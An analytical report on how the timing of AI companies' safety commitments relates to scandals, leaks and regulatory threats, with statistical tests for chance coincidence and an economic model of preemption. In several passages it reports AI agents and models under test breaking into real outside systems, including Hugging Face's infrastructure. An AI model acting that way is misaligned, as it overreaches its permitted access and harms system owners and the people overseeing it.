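# When AI companies make safety commitments: their timing relative to scandals, leaks and regulatory threats

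## What counts as a commitment, a trigger and a reaction

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have published safety commitments since about 2016. Some are short lists of ethical principles, and others are detailed policies stating which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release. Many appeared within weeks or months of a staff protest, a leak, a lawsuit or a new bill, and critics have long suspected that companies commit to safety mainly when forced to. This raises two questions: how often and how soon commitments followed pressure, and whether commitments made under pressure are weaker, or are abandoned sooner, than those a company made on its own schedule.

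Dates alone do not establish what counts as a trigger or a reaction, as a case from 2026 shows. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. On 21 July, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revealed that its own models had taken part (Fortune, 2026). On 18 August, 33 days after the first disclosure and 28 days after the second, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced new safeguards and a two-week pause in part of the company's training, and named the incident as a reason.

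OpenAI's statement has at least three or four possible causes. It followed the break-in, but in the same paragraph OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the break-in, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own policy. On the day of the announcement, the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Lawmakers were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), an article on a member of Congress's website. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation that same August, according to a later press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General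 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### What companies promise, and what a broken promise costs

A commitment is a public, dated statement in which an AI developer says it will do, or not do, something for safety reasons. Unpublished internal rules and executives' general expressions of worry do not count. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts each promise within a document separately, whether it is worded as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may". The whole document is a better unit for studying timing because the date applies to the document.

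Ethical principles are the loosest kind of commitment, and Google's AI Principles of June 2018 are the standard example. A company that breaks its principles damages its reputation if staff or reporters notice, but no regulator fines it for the breach. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) records the complaint that such documents are "toothless".

A safety framework is more exact. In it, a company sets danger thresholds for its most capable models and says what it will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from 2023. Some frameworks include a pause clause, a promise to stop training or release if the safeguards are not ready. A company that broke its framework used to risk little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to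 publish a framework and follow it. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the penalty for failing to follow it at up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a design in which government trusts companies to write their own risk practices but has the power to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes.

For comparison with a fine of that size, experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power just to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover that incident at all.

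Governance bodies are a third kind of commitment. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 it would set up a Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside security practitioners who advise its teams. An advisory council cannot fine the company it advises, and a company that ignores its council's advice may never have to admit it. An embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor to whom an AI company gives employee-like access, is harder to ignore.

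Companies also make pledges to governments, such as the White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which carry no penalty for non-compliance. Product safeguards protect users directly. Character.AI, a chatbot company, introduced age verification while it faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and it would risk similar lawsuits if it dropped the measure.

The remaining commitments are pauses, which reverse the usual costs. Keeping the promise is expensive (OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays" to its research), while quietly resuming early would save money and be hard for outsiders to detect, though a prosecutor with subpoena power might. California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing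 advanced models without adequate safeguards. If a court accepts that theory, breaking a safety statement could create legal liability even where no AI statute applies.

### Triggers and the people behind them

A trigger is a dated event, inside or outside the company, that could have prompted a commitment. Calling an event a trigger does not mean it did prompt one. The lag is the number of days between the trigger becoming public and the company announcing the commitment.

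Staff apply pressure through letters, resignations and leaks. For example, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that Google's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract, was exposed in March 2018 and that 3,000 employees signed an open letter in April, two months before the company published its AI principles.

Reporters seldom create the underlying event, but they decide when it becomes public, and companies fear them. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies about what had moved their employers to spend more on responsible AI. All 16 mentioned bad press, and several kept lists of other firms' failures to show their bosses. But the same fear led one interviewee's company to keep quiet about its responsible AI work, because a public claim would have invited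 criticism. Press pressure may therefore prevent some commitments as well as prompt others, and there is no record of the ones it prevents.

In the courts, pressure comes from injured users, their families and the advocacy groups that coordinate their cases. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found that the organisations under challenge usually resisted by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, withholding evidence, or making small concessions and delaying the rest. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech while also changing the product. A lawsuit can therefore be a real trigger even if the company reacts many months later.

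Legislators and other officials press companies with bills, investigations and direct requests. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) notes in its summary of a survey of corporate governance that investors, business partners and industry groups also have influence. These groups can apply much of their pressure in private, so any record built from public dates will undercount it.

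A company's own test results differ from other triggers because the pressure comes from its researchers and safety staff, and the company controls when the public learns of the results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed its finding about Astra on 7 August 2026 and said at the same time that it would slow the model's development. The lag between disclosure and reaction is therefore zero, but we can't infer from it how long the company had known.

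Because a short lag can mislead, each pairing of trigger and commitment also needs a link grade, which measures how well the evidence connects them. The grade is "named" if the company names the trigger in its own text, "attributed" if insiders or reporters make the connection, "timing only" if only the dates suggest it, and "none" if no trigger is visible. A commitment is reactive if its grade is "named" or "attributed". By this test, OpenAI's August statement is reactive, with the Hugging Face incident as a named trigger, whatever the company told reporters about it. The California investigation gets "timing only".

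### Five explanations of timing

Even when a trigger is named, people can still disagree about why a commitment came when it did. Five distinct explanations are possible, and a single commitment can fit several.

The simplest explanation is reaction, meaning that something went wrong and the company promised to prevent a repeat. One practitioner whom Angelina Wang and her co-authors interviewed said that the "impetus for change usually comes when something bad happens". If this explanation is right, the commitment would not have come when it did, or perhaps at all, without the event.

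Preemption means making a voluntary commitment to prevent a stricter law from being demanded or passed, so the company is responding to something that has not happened yet. Another interviewee reasoned that if private actors failed to act, stricter requirements would probably follow, and that these might be harder to meet than the voluntary work. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), reviewing a study of early ethics documents, says that those from private organisations mostly promoted self-regulation to prevent stringent rules. It also warns that when a document doesn't state its motives, readers can only guess them from who wrote it.

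Companies sometimes publish safety documents to meet a deadline set by others. OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. A legal duty can explain why such a document appeared when it did without explaining everything in it, since the company may have followed some of the practices for years.

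Imitation of a rival is harder to identify. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks by November of that year, with over half of the frameworks announced in 2025. This clustering could reflect copying, or it could reflect the joint safety commitments that companies made to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The August 2026 pause is a clearer test, because Anthropic, the rival that develops the Claude models, did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause. The vocabulary did spread, as all the leading companies adopted the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it.

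Last, a company may be carrying out its own plan as its models grow more capable. OpenAI described its August measures this way, as part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's framework lends some support to this account, since it already required OpenAI to slow down when a model reached the critical level, and Astra appeared to have reached it. The plan does less to explain why OpenAI also extended its monitoring that month to types of training and testing it had not covered before. Companies also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because it makes them look foresighted.

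Interview studies cannot show which explanation is most common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of such research, lists reputation, user demand and present or future regulation among the motives practitioners appeal to, which confirms that several of the five explanations are real. Angelina Wang's interviewees worked largely on fairness and bias, in banks, hospitals and entertainment firms as well as technology companies, so their experience may not apply to the few frontier developers.

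### Rigour, follow-through and durability

Whether pressure produces worse commitments depends on what "worse" means. Rigour is how specific, demanding and checkable a commitment is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power; the best earned 34% and the median was 18%. Follow-through is whether the company does what it said. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their pledges, and the average score was 53%. Durability is how long a commitment lasts before the company weakens, ignores or withdraws it. Of the changes Zhu traced between successive versions of safety frameworks, 75% weakened or removed a promise.

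A commitment can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. That is specific enough for an outsider to check. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI published no tiers for any of the next three major releases, the first of which came in June, weeks after the promise. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law.

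Whether or not early commitments are more sincere than late ones, they have a practical disadvantage because companies write them before anyone has seen the dangers they address. Most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, when many of the risks in it were theoretical. A promise about a distant threshold is also easy to make. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop protective measures later instead of specifying them in advance.

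After a failure, a company knows what went wrong and can make a more precise commitment. OpenAI's August statement sets a target of 30 minutes for its monitoring system to raise an alert. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to halt the activity. An auditor with access to the logs could test whether OpenAI meets these targets. Companies that commit later can also copy their competitors. One that adopted every competitor's best practice would score 54% on Stelling and colleagues' scale, three times the median.

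Some evidence points the other way. Although the 2023 framework was old and theoretical, it required OpenAI to slow down in 2026, and the company did. In the audit of the White House pledges, earlier signatories tended to score higher. However, the six top scorers all signed in the first round and were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, so the scores cannot show whether signing early made a difference or whether the best-resourced companies happened to sign first.

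### Four phases, 2016 to 2026

Companies made different kinds of commitment at different times. From 2016 to 2020 they mostly published ethics principles, while governments, universities and civil society groups published similar documents. These documents addressed concerns about bias, surveillance and military use in general terms.

Frontier safety frameworks were the main type of commitment from 2023 to 2025. Attention moved to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, and companies began to write down thresholds and pause clauses. Governments first made requests and held summits, then passed laws that refer directly to the frameworks.

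Since 2024, companies have also committed to measures to protect users, separately from the frameworks. These measures address harm to identifiable people, often teenagers who talk to chatbots. The pressure to adopt them comes mainly from families and their lawyers.

In 2026 the triggers came from the companies' own laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had got into real outside systems, and OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety concerns for the first time. By then California could fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise a company made in the days after an incident could have legal consequences, which Google's principles never had.

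## How to tell a reaction from a coincidence

OpenAI announced its August 2026 safeguards 28 days after it revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The company named the break-in as a reason, so readers don't have to infer the link from the date. If it hadn't, the 28-day gap would have been weak evidence of a link, because scandals, leaks and bills about AI are now so frequent that almost any announcement comes soon after one.

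### How often dates match by chance

Suppose triggers arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per day, and a company picks the date of a commitment without any regard to them. The chance that at least one trigger falls in the *w* days before the commitment is

1 − exp(−*rw*)

To see why, take a record of *T* days containing *N* triggers. Each trigger has probability *w*/*T* of landing in the window, so it misses with probability 1 − *w*/*T*, and all *N* miss with probability (1 − *w*/*T*)^*N*. For a long record, this is very nearly exp(−*Nw*/*T*), or exp(−*rw*), since *N*/*T* is the rate *r*. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) derives the same probability for a method that tests whether one kind of event tends to precede another, and applies the method to floods and epidemics.

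With one trigger every 30 days, *r* is 1/30. For a 30-day window, *rw* is 1 and the chance of a match is 63%. For a seven-day window, the chance is 21%. If companies timed 20 commitments without regard to triggers, about 12.6 would still fall within 30 days of one, and about 4.2 within seven days.

If 15 of the 20 have a trigger in the preceding 30 days, that is weak evidence of a reaction, because chance alone gives 15 or more matches about 20% of the time (the sum of the binomial probabilities for 15 to 20 successes in 20 trials). Ten matches within seven days would be much better evidence, since chance gives ten or more only 0.35% of the time.

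That conclusion depends heavily on how often triggers occur. At three a month, the expected number of matches within a week rises to about ten, so the result that looked improbable becomes the most likely one. The 30-day window becomes useless, because all 20 commitments would match by luck 36% of the time.

| Trigger rate | Window | Chance that one commitment matches | Expected matches among 20 | Chance of a high count |
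|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 30 days | 30 days | 63% | 12.6 | 15 or more: 20% |
| One every 30 days | 7 days | 21% | 4.2 | 10 or more: 0.35% |
| Three every 30 days | 30 days | 95% | 19.0 | 15 or more: over 99.9% |
| Three every 30 days | 7 days | 50% | 10.1 | 10 or more: 60% |

The real rate depends on which events count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures, recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At nearly one incident a day, even a one-day window has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A separate monitor from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Most of these events, such as car crashes and deepfake scams, have no bearing on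 whether a laboratory writes a safety framework, so the full count is too broad. But the right rate is still higher than a list of famous scandals suggests, because it has to include every event the analyst would have accepted as the trigger had it fallen in the right week.

### When events come in bunches

The formula assumes that triggers arrive independently and at a steady rate. In practice, a leak leads to a hearing, and the hearing to a bill, within a few weeks. If triggers come in groups of four, with one group every 120 days on average, there is still an average of one trigger per 30 days, but far fewer dates fall within 30 days of a trigger. A commitment made on a random date then has a 22% chance of a match, far below the 63% the formula gives.

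The error goes the other way if commitments cluster in the same periods as triggers, and it is then more dangerous because it makes coincidence look like cause. For example, a third of the calendar might have three triggers a month and the rest none, while companies make all 20 commitments well inside the busy periods for unrelated reasons. About ten commitments would then follow a trigger within a week. An analyst who uses the long-run average would expect 4.2, find ten, and wrongly report odds of 280 to 1 against coincidence.

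Such shared busy periods are likely in AI. Within a few months, a more capable model can cause an incident, alarm legislators and force its developer to write new safeguards, without any of these causing the others. Donges and colleagues warn of the same problem in their data, where floods and epidemics cluster in the tropical rainy season.

Commitments also cluster in time. Seven companies signed the first round of White House pledges in July 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Five frameworks published in response to one deadline are closer to one observation than to five. If the 20 commitments in the example came in five batches of four, each on a single date, the chance of ten or more matches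 within a week would be 6% instead of 0.35%.

Where these assumptions fail, Donges and colleagues recommend simulation. A computer assigns random dates to the events thousands of times, and the analyst counts how often the matches reach the observed number. To account for the bunching, the simulation has to move whole clusters and keep them inside busy or quiet periods. A cruder check, which needs no computer, is to compare the number of commitments that have a trigger in the 30 days before them with the number that have one in the 30 days after. If the two numbers are similar, the dates give no evidence of reaction, since a company can't react to something that hasn't happened (unless it had advance warning).

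Tests of this kind can work on human behaviour even with few events. Scharwächter and Müller (2020), in *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?*, compared 17 severe Islamist terrorist attacks between 2015 and 2017 with daily counts of an anti-Muslim hashtag on Twitter. After correcting for the tendency of busy days to follow one another, they found that the attacks systematically triggered bursts of posts. Reactions on Twitter are easier to detect than company commitments in one respect, because anyone can post within hours, while companies may take months to draft a policy.

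No published study seems to have run such a test on AI companies' safety commitments. Wang and colleagues' audit of the White House pledges measured whether companies kept them but did not examine what came before them. The nearest work looks at risk warnings instead of commitments. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before and after each one. In half of the cases the company never disclosed that type of risk, and in 44.5% it disclosed it both before and after. In 5.2% it added the risk only afterwards, and in 1% it revised its text in a way that referred to the incident.

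On that evidence, companies rarely rewrite their legal filings because of a particular incident. The finding is weak evidence about safety commitments, because the filings are written for investors and warn of risks without promising to do anything about them. Even the 5.2% may overstate the reaction. The share of large American companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, so some firms would have added the warning that year anyway.

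### Rules for a fair record

An analyst has to set the rules for matching commitments to triggers before looking at the dates. An analyst who chooses the scandal, the starting date and the time window afterwards can match nearly any commitment to a trigger.

The list should start from commitments, not from scandals. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with a report that the editors had tagged as an official response. Editors began tagging in 2023, so the true number is higher, but even among newer incidents the share was 5.8%. Most scandals on a list that starts from scandals would therefore have no official response, and the ones people remember are likely to be those that got one. Such a list would also leave out every commitment that no scandal preceded.

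METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already compiled a suitable list of safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It includes companies because they published a policy, regardless of what happened the month before. No comparable list covers product safeguards. Companies change their products constantly, and reporters tend to notice the changes that follow a lawsuit, so any collection of these changes will make companies look more reactive than they are.

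Lags are measured from the day a trigger became public, so the record needs both disclosure dates for an event that came out in stages, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Companies usually knew about a trigger earlier, but outsiders can seldom tell when. If a court filing or an interview later reveals that private date, the record should include it alongside the public one but still measure the lag from the public date. Otherwise, the lags of companies that leak more will not be comparable with those of other companies.

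A company can pause a training run in a day, but a detailed framework with thresholds and sign-offs takes far longer to produce. If one appears three days after a scandal, most of it was probably already drafted, though the company may have changed the publication date or added a paragraph in response. Allowing for drafting time means using wider windows for longer documents, which makes chance matches more likely. If triggers occur at random about once a month, a 180-day window will contain at least one 99.8% of the time. Dates alone therefore can't show that a long document was a reaction.

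The link grade therefore has to rest on evidence other than the lag, and even a one-day gap can't by itself raise a pairing above "timing only". The record should also list rival triggers, meaning every other event in the window that could plausibly have had the same effect. If it lists only the most dramatic candidate, readers can't judge the choice.

### Evidence stronger than a date

The most direct evidence of a reaction is a company naming the event in its announcement, but this is not conclusive. A company can cite a scandal to make measures it had planned for a year look responsive. Nor does leaving the scandal out rule out a reaction, since the company's lawyers may not want it mentioned.

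The content of a commitment can help show whether it was a reaction to an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues sort changes to company filings into three grades that also suit safety commitments well. A revision is incident-specific if the new text refers to the technology, product or harm involved, risk-specific if it only adds something about that type of risk, and unspecific if it does neither. If a model broke into a system during testing, a promise to monitor test runs would be incident-specific, a promise to take cyberattacks more seriously would be risk-specific, and a paragraph on the company's values would be unspecific.

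The content of an announcement can suggest that it had two triggers. OpenAI's August 2026 package included stronger monitoring throughout development, which fits the Hugging Face break-in. It also included a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. Axios connected the rewrite to models approaching the framework's critical thresholds, which fits the Astra finding better.

Comparing companies helps separate a reaction to a scandal from a response to events that affect the whole industry. If a scandal exposes one developer, its rivals still face the same laws, technology and news media, so a change at that developer alone is hard to attribute to those shared conditions. An audit of facial-analysis systems allowed such a comparison because it named some companies and not others. The method tends to underestimate a scandal's effect, because rivals who fear being next may act too. It also requires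 a real difference in exposure, which was missing in the case of OpenAI's pause. Anthropic's models had also breached real systems, so exposure can't explain why OpenAI paused and Anthropic didn't.

Internal documents and sworn testimony come closest to showing why a company made a commitment. They are scarce and surface mostly through lawsuits and leaks, so the evidence is best for companies already in trouble. Unnamed insiders are more common sources, but they have their own interests, and a company's press office may have sent them.

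### The standards-body talks of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed creating a standards body for the AI industry. The week before, a researcher had left Anthropic and publicly warned about the industry's risks. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development. Going by the dates, the industry became alarmed and moved to regulate itself within days.

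The dates are misleading because the companies were discussing a standards body before the events that seem to have prompted the talks. CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, led to the talks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, also reports that the talks were under way before that week's alarm. People familiar with the talks told The Information that the discussions began before Amodei's call (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

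The essay appeared on 14 July, 62 days before the CNN report. That gap measures how long the talks took to reach the press, not how long the companies took to begin them. The September alarm cannot have started the talks, though it may well have affected the publicity by making sources more willing to speak and OpenAI more willing to confirm.

In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under SEC oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories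 if the danger became serious enough.

The companies' plan closely matches this proposal, and both use FINRA as a model. But the plan also fits Amodei's call for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, so its content would not have settled the question without the insiders' account of the order of events.

Hassabis names no incident in the essay and argues from the speed of progress and the risks of cyber, biological and nuclear misuse. But in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described the US government's treatment of Anthropic in June as "a bit of a wake-up call". An export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. The order could have prompted the essay, but Hassabis had also spent months briefing officials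 and other laboratory heads before he published, so it more likely strengthened his case than gave him the idea. Others were thinking about standards too. On 17 June, AI executives discussed an international standards forum with heads of state at the G7 summit, an idea that Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

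None of this was strictly a commitment yet, because Hassabis had made a proposal to a government and the talks were not binding. By late September the three companies hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight, but gave that up after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. So the political event that shaped the plan was the failure of that order, not the week of resignations and warnings.

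### Threats that companies hear about first

The opposite mistake is to call a commitment unprompted because no public event came before it. Companies often learn of a threat before the public does. On 4 May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a government review process for new AI models. Officials had described some of the plans to executives of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). If one of these companies had published a new testing policy on 1 May, it would have done so three days before the news report, and anyone working from public dates would have graded the link "none".

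The same thing happened with the executive order that grew out of those plans. Fortune (2026) reported that government departments negotiated over its wording for weeks and briefed the leading AI companies on its content. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support for its voluntary vetting system, but opponents including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against the order at the last minute, and President Trump backed off. If such a plan is dropped before any reporter hears of it, a company may have changed its policy in response to a threat that left no public record.

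Some commitments graded "none" will therefore have had a hidden trigger, and some that nothing prompted will be graded "timing only" because an unrelated event happened shortly before them. The number of unprompted commitments could thus be higher or lower than the number graded "none". Hidden triggers are also unlikely to be spread evenly across companies. The White House briefed three of the largest developers in advance, while a small company would have read about the plan in the newspaper. The best-connected companies will have had the most hidden triggers, and they also publish many of the most detailed commitments.

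## Why a company facing regulation commits early

A company that learns of a possible law early can try to preempt it with a voluntary commitment, which may cost less than complying with the law would have. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) worked out when preemption is profitable. They studied pollution but expected their reasoning to apply more widely. In 1995, for example, six Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives to try to prevent legal restrictions.

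### How the model works

On one side of the model are identical firms whose product causes pollution. On the other are consumers, who buy the product but dislike the pollution. Events unfold in three stages:

1. The firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none. They can't reverse the cut later.
2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. Organising has a fixed cost, because people have to learn how the pollution affects them and agree on a strategy, and lobbying costs more on top. If consumers campaign, the firms lobby against them, and the resulting law depends on how much each side spends.
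3. The firms compete for customers, each deciding how much to produce given the pollution controls it now has to pay for.

Maxwell and colleagues solve the model backwards because what the firms volunteer depends on what they expect consumers to do. Preemption requires that consumers do at least as well by not campaigning as by campaigning, and that the firms earn at least as much by making the voluntary cut as by making none and fighting the law.

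In symbols, let *z* be the restraint the firms volunteer and *T*(*z*) the total restraint after a campaign that starts from *z*. Each consumer spends *m*(*z*) on lobbying and *f* on organising, and *U* is the value a consumer places on a given level of restraint. Consumers stay at home if

*U*(*z*) ≥ *U*(*T*(*z*)) − *m*(*z*) − *f*

If π is a firm's profit and *k* is what it would spend on lobbying against a law, the firm is willing to volunteer *z* if

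π(*z*) ≥ π(*T*(0)) − *k*

The firms look for the smallest voluntary commitment, *z*, that keeps consumers from lobbying for regulation. If that commitment would cost them more than a political fight over regulation, they make no commitment.

A toy example, much simpler than the model, shows this. Suppose a campaign would win the public a rule worth 10 but cost 4. The public would come out 6 ahead, so a pledge worth 6 is enough to stop it from campaigning. If campaigning costs 7, a pledge worth 3 is enough. If it costs 10 or more, the public will not campaign anyway, so the firms do not need to pledge anything.

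Preemption can fail when campaigning costs the public very little, because the public can still campaign for more after the firms make a pledge. Suppose a campaign would win 10 units of restraint if the firms pledged nothing, and each unit they pledge raises that total by a quarter of a unit. Each unit of restraint costs the firms 1 and is worth 1 to the public. Lobbying against a law costs the firms another 1, so fighting without a pledge costs them 11. If campaigning costs the public 4, a pledge of 8 prevents a campaign and saves the firms 3, since a campaign would bring the total to 12 and leave the public with the same 8 after costs. But if campaigning costs only 1, the pledge has to be 12, so the firms would rather fight at a cost of 11.

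In this model, a scandal can prompt a commitment even if nobody has proposed a bill. The scandal informs people and brings them together, which makes it easier for them to organise, and it may also make them value a rule more. The firms then have to offer more to keep them from organising.

Each firm would prefer its rivals to make the cuts needed to preempt a law, because it would benefit without making any itself. Firms acting separately can still preempt a law when a small cut is enough, because each knows that the effort would fail without its own contribution. Firms that coordinate can do so in more situations. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting competitors agree on voluntary limits. Such agreements can lead to antitrust claims, however, as in the 2026 suit accusing AI companies of agreeing to slow development.

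### The evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. Total releases fell by 40%, although regulation did not require cuts. If the threat of a law was responsible, releases should have been lower in states where the threat was greater. The economists' main measure of the threat was the number of members per thousand residents in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members care about pollution and are already organised, so they can campaign more easily.

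Comparing membership directly with pollution could mislead, because pollution may also affect membership. People might join because their state is dirty, or environmentalists might move to clean states. The economists therefore used two-stage least squares, which first predicts each state's membership from characteristics such as education and voting, and then relates pollution to the predicted membership. In the 1998 working-paper version of the article, one extra member per thousand residents was associated with a fall of 0.018 in the ratio of releases to the value of goods shipped, or about 5% of the average ratio of 0.357 across states and years. The result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

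That supports the model, but it explains little of the 40% fall. Releases relative to shipments were also falling by 0.033 a year for unidentified reasons, so an extra member per thousand had about the same effect as six or seven months of that decline. The method also assumes that education and voting affect pollution only through membership, which is doubtful because states with more graduates may have newer factories.

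Companies may cut pollution because of publicity rather than the threat of regulation. A 1986 US law made companies report their toxic chemical releases, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study which found that the firms whose share prices fell most on that news later cut emissions more than their industry peers. Maxwell and colleagues think the disclosures made it easier for the public to organise, but the firms may have been trying to reassure investors.

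In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency also asked firms to cut the same 17 chemicals voluntarily, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that companies had to report. The request may have signalled that a law would follow, as the economists suggest, but it also offered firms favourable publicity.

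Montana was the only state where releases per dollar of goods did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that organising there was still too difficult, and note that a copper company had dominated the state's politics for decades. This fits the model's prediction that firms offer nothing to a public that can't organise, but it is only one state, and they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

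### Do voluntary programmes reduce demand for a law?

The chemical data don't show whether firms' actions made anyone less interested in a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this directly in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

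Later experiments cast doubt on the result for the general public. For *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023), Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two preregistered studies with more than 2,800 participants, designed to represent the American population. In one, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's plastic waste pledges and found no significant effect on support for bottle deposit laws. The pledges made the company look more moral and credible, but no better able to persuade people for or against a law.

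Their other study used insecticides that harm bees, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect. Participants who read about Walmart's voluntary efforts became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about 3 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues found signs of two opposing influences. Participants thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support for a law, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support.

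Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of a pledge by a whole industry. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant result.

Pledges may still influence activists and officials, whom Kim and colleagues did not test. Those groups may matter more than the public, because a small number of people often decide whether to start a campaign or drop a bill. The White House officials who briefed AI companies on their plans in spring 2026, for instance, could have changed those plans without any shift in public opinion.

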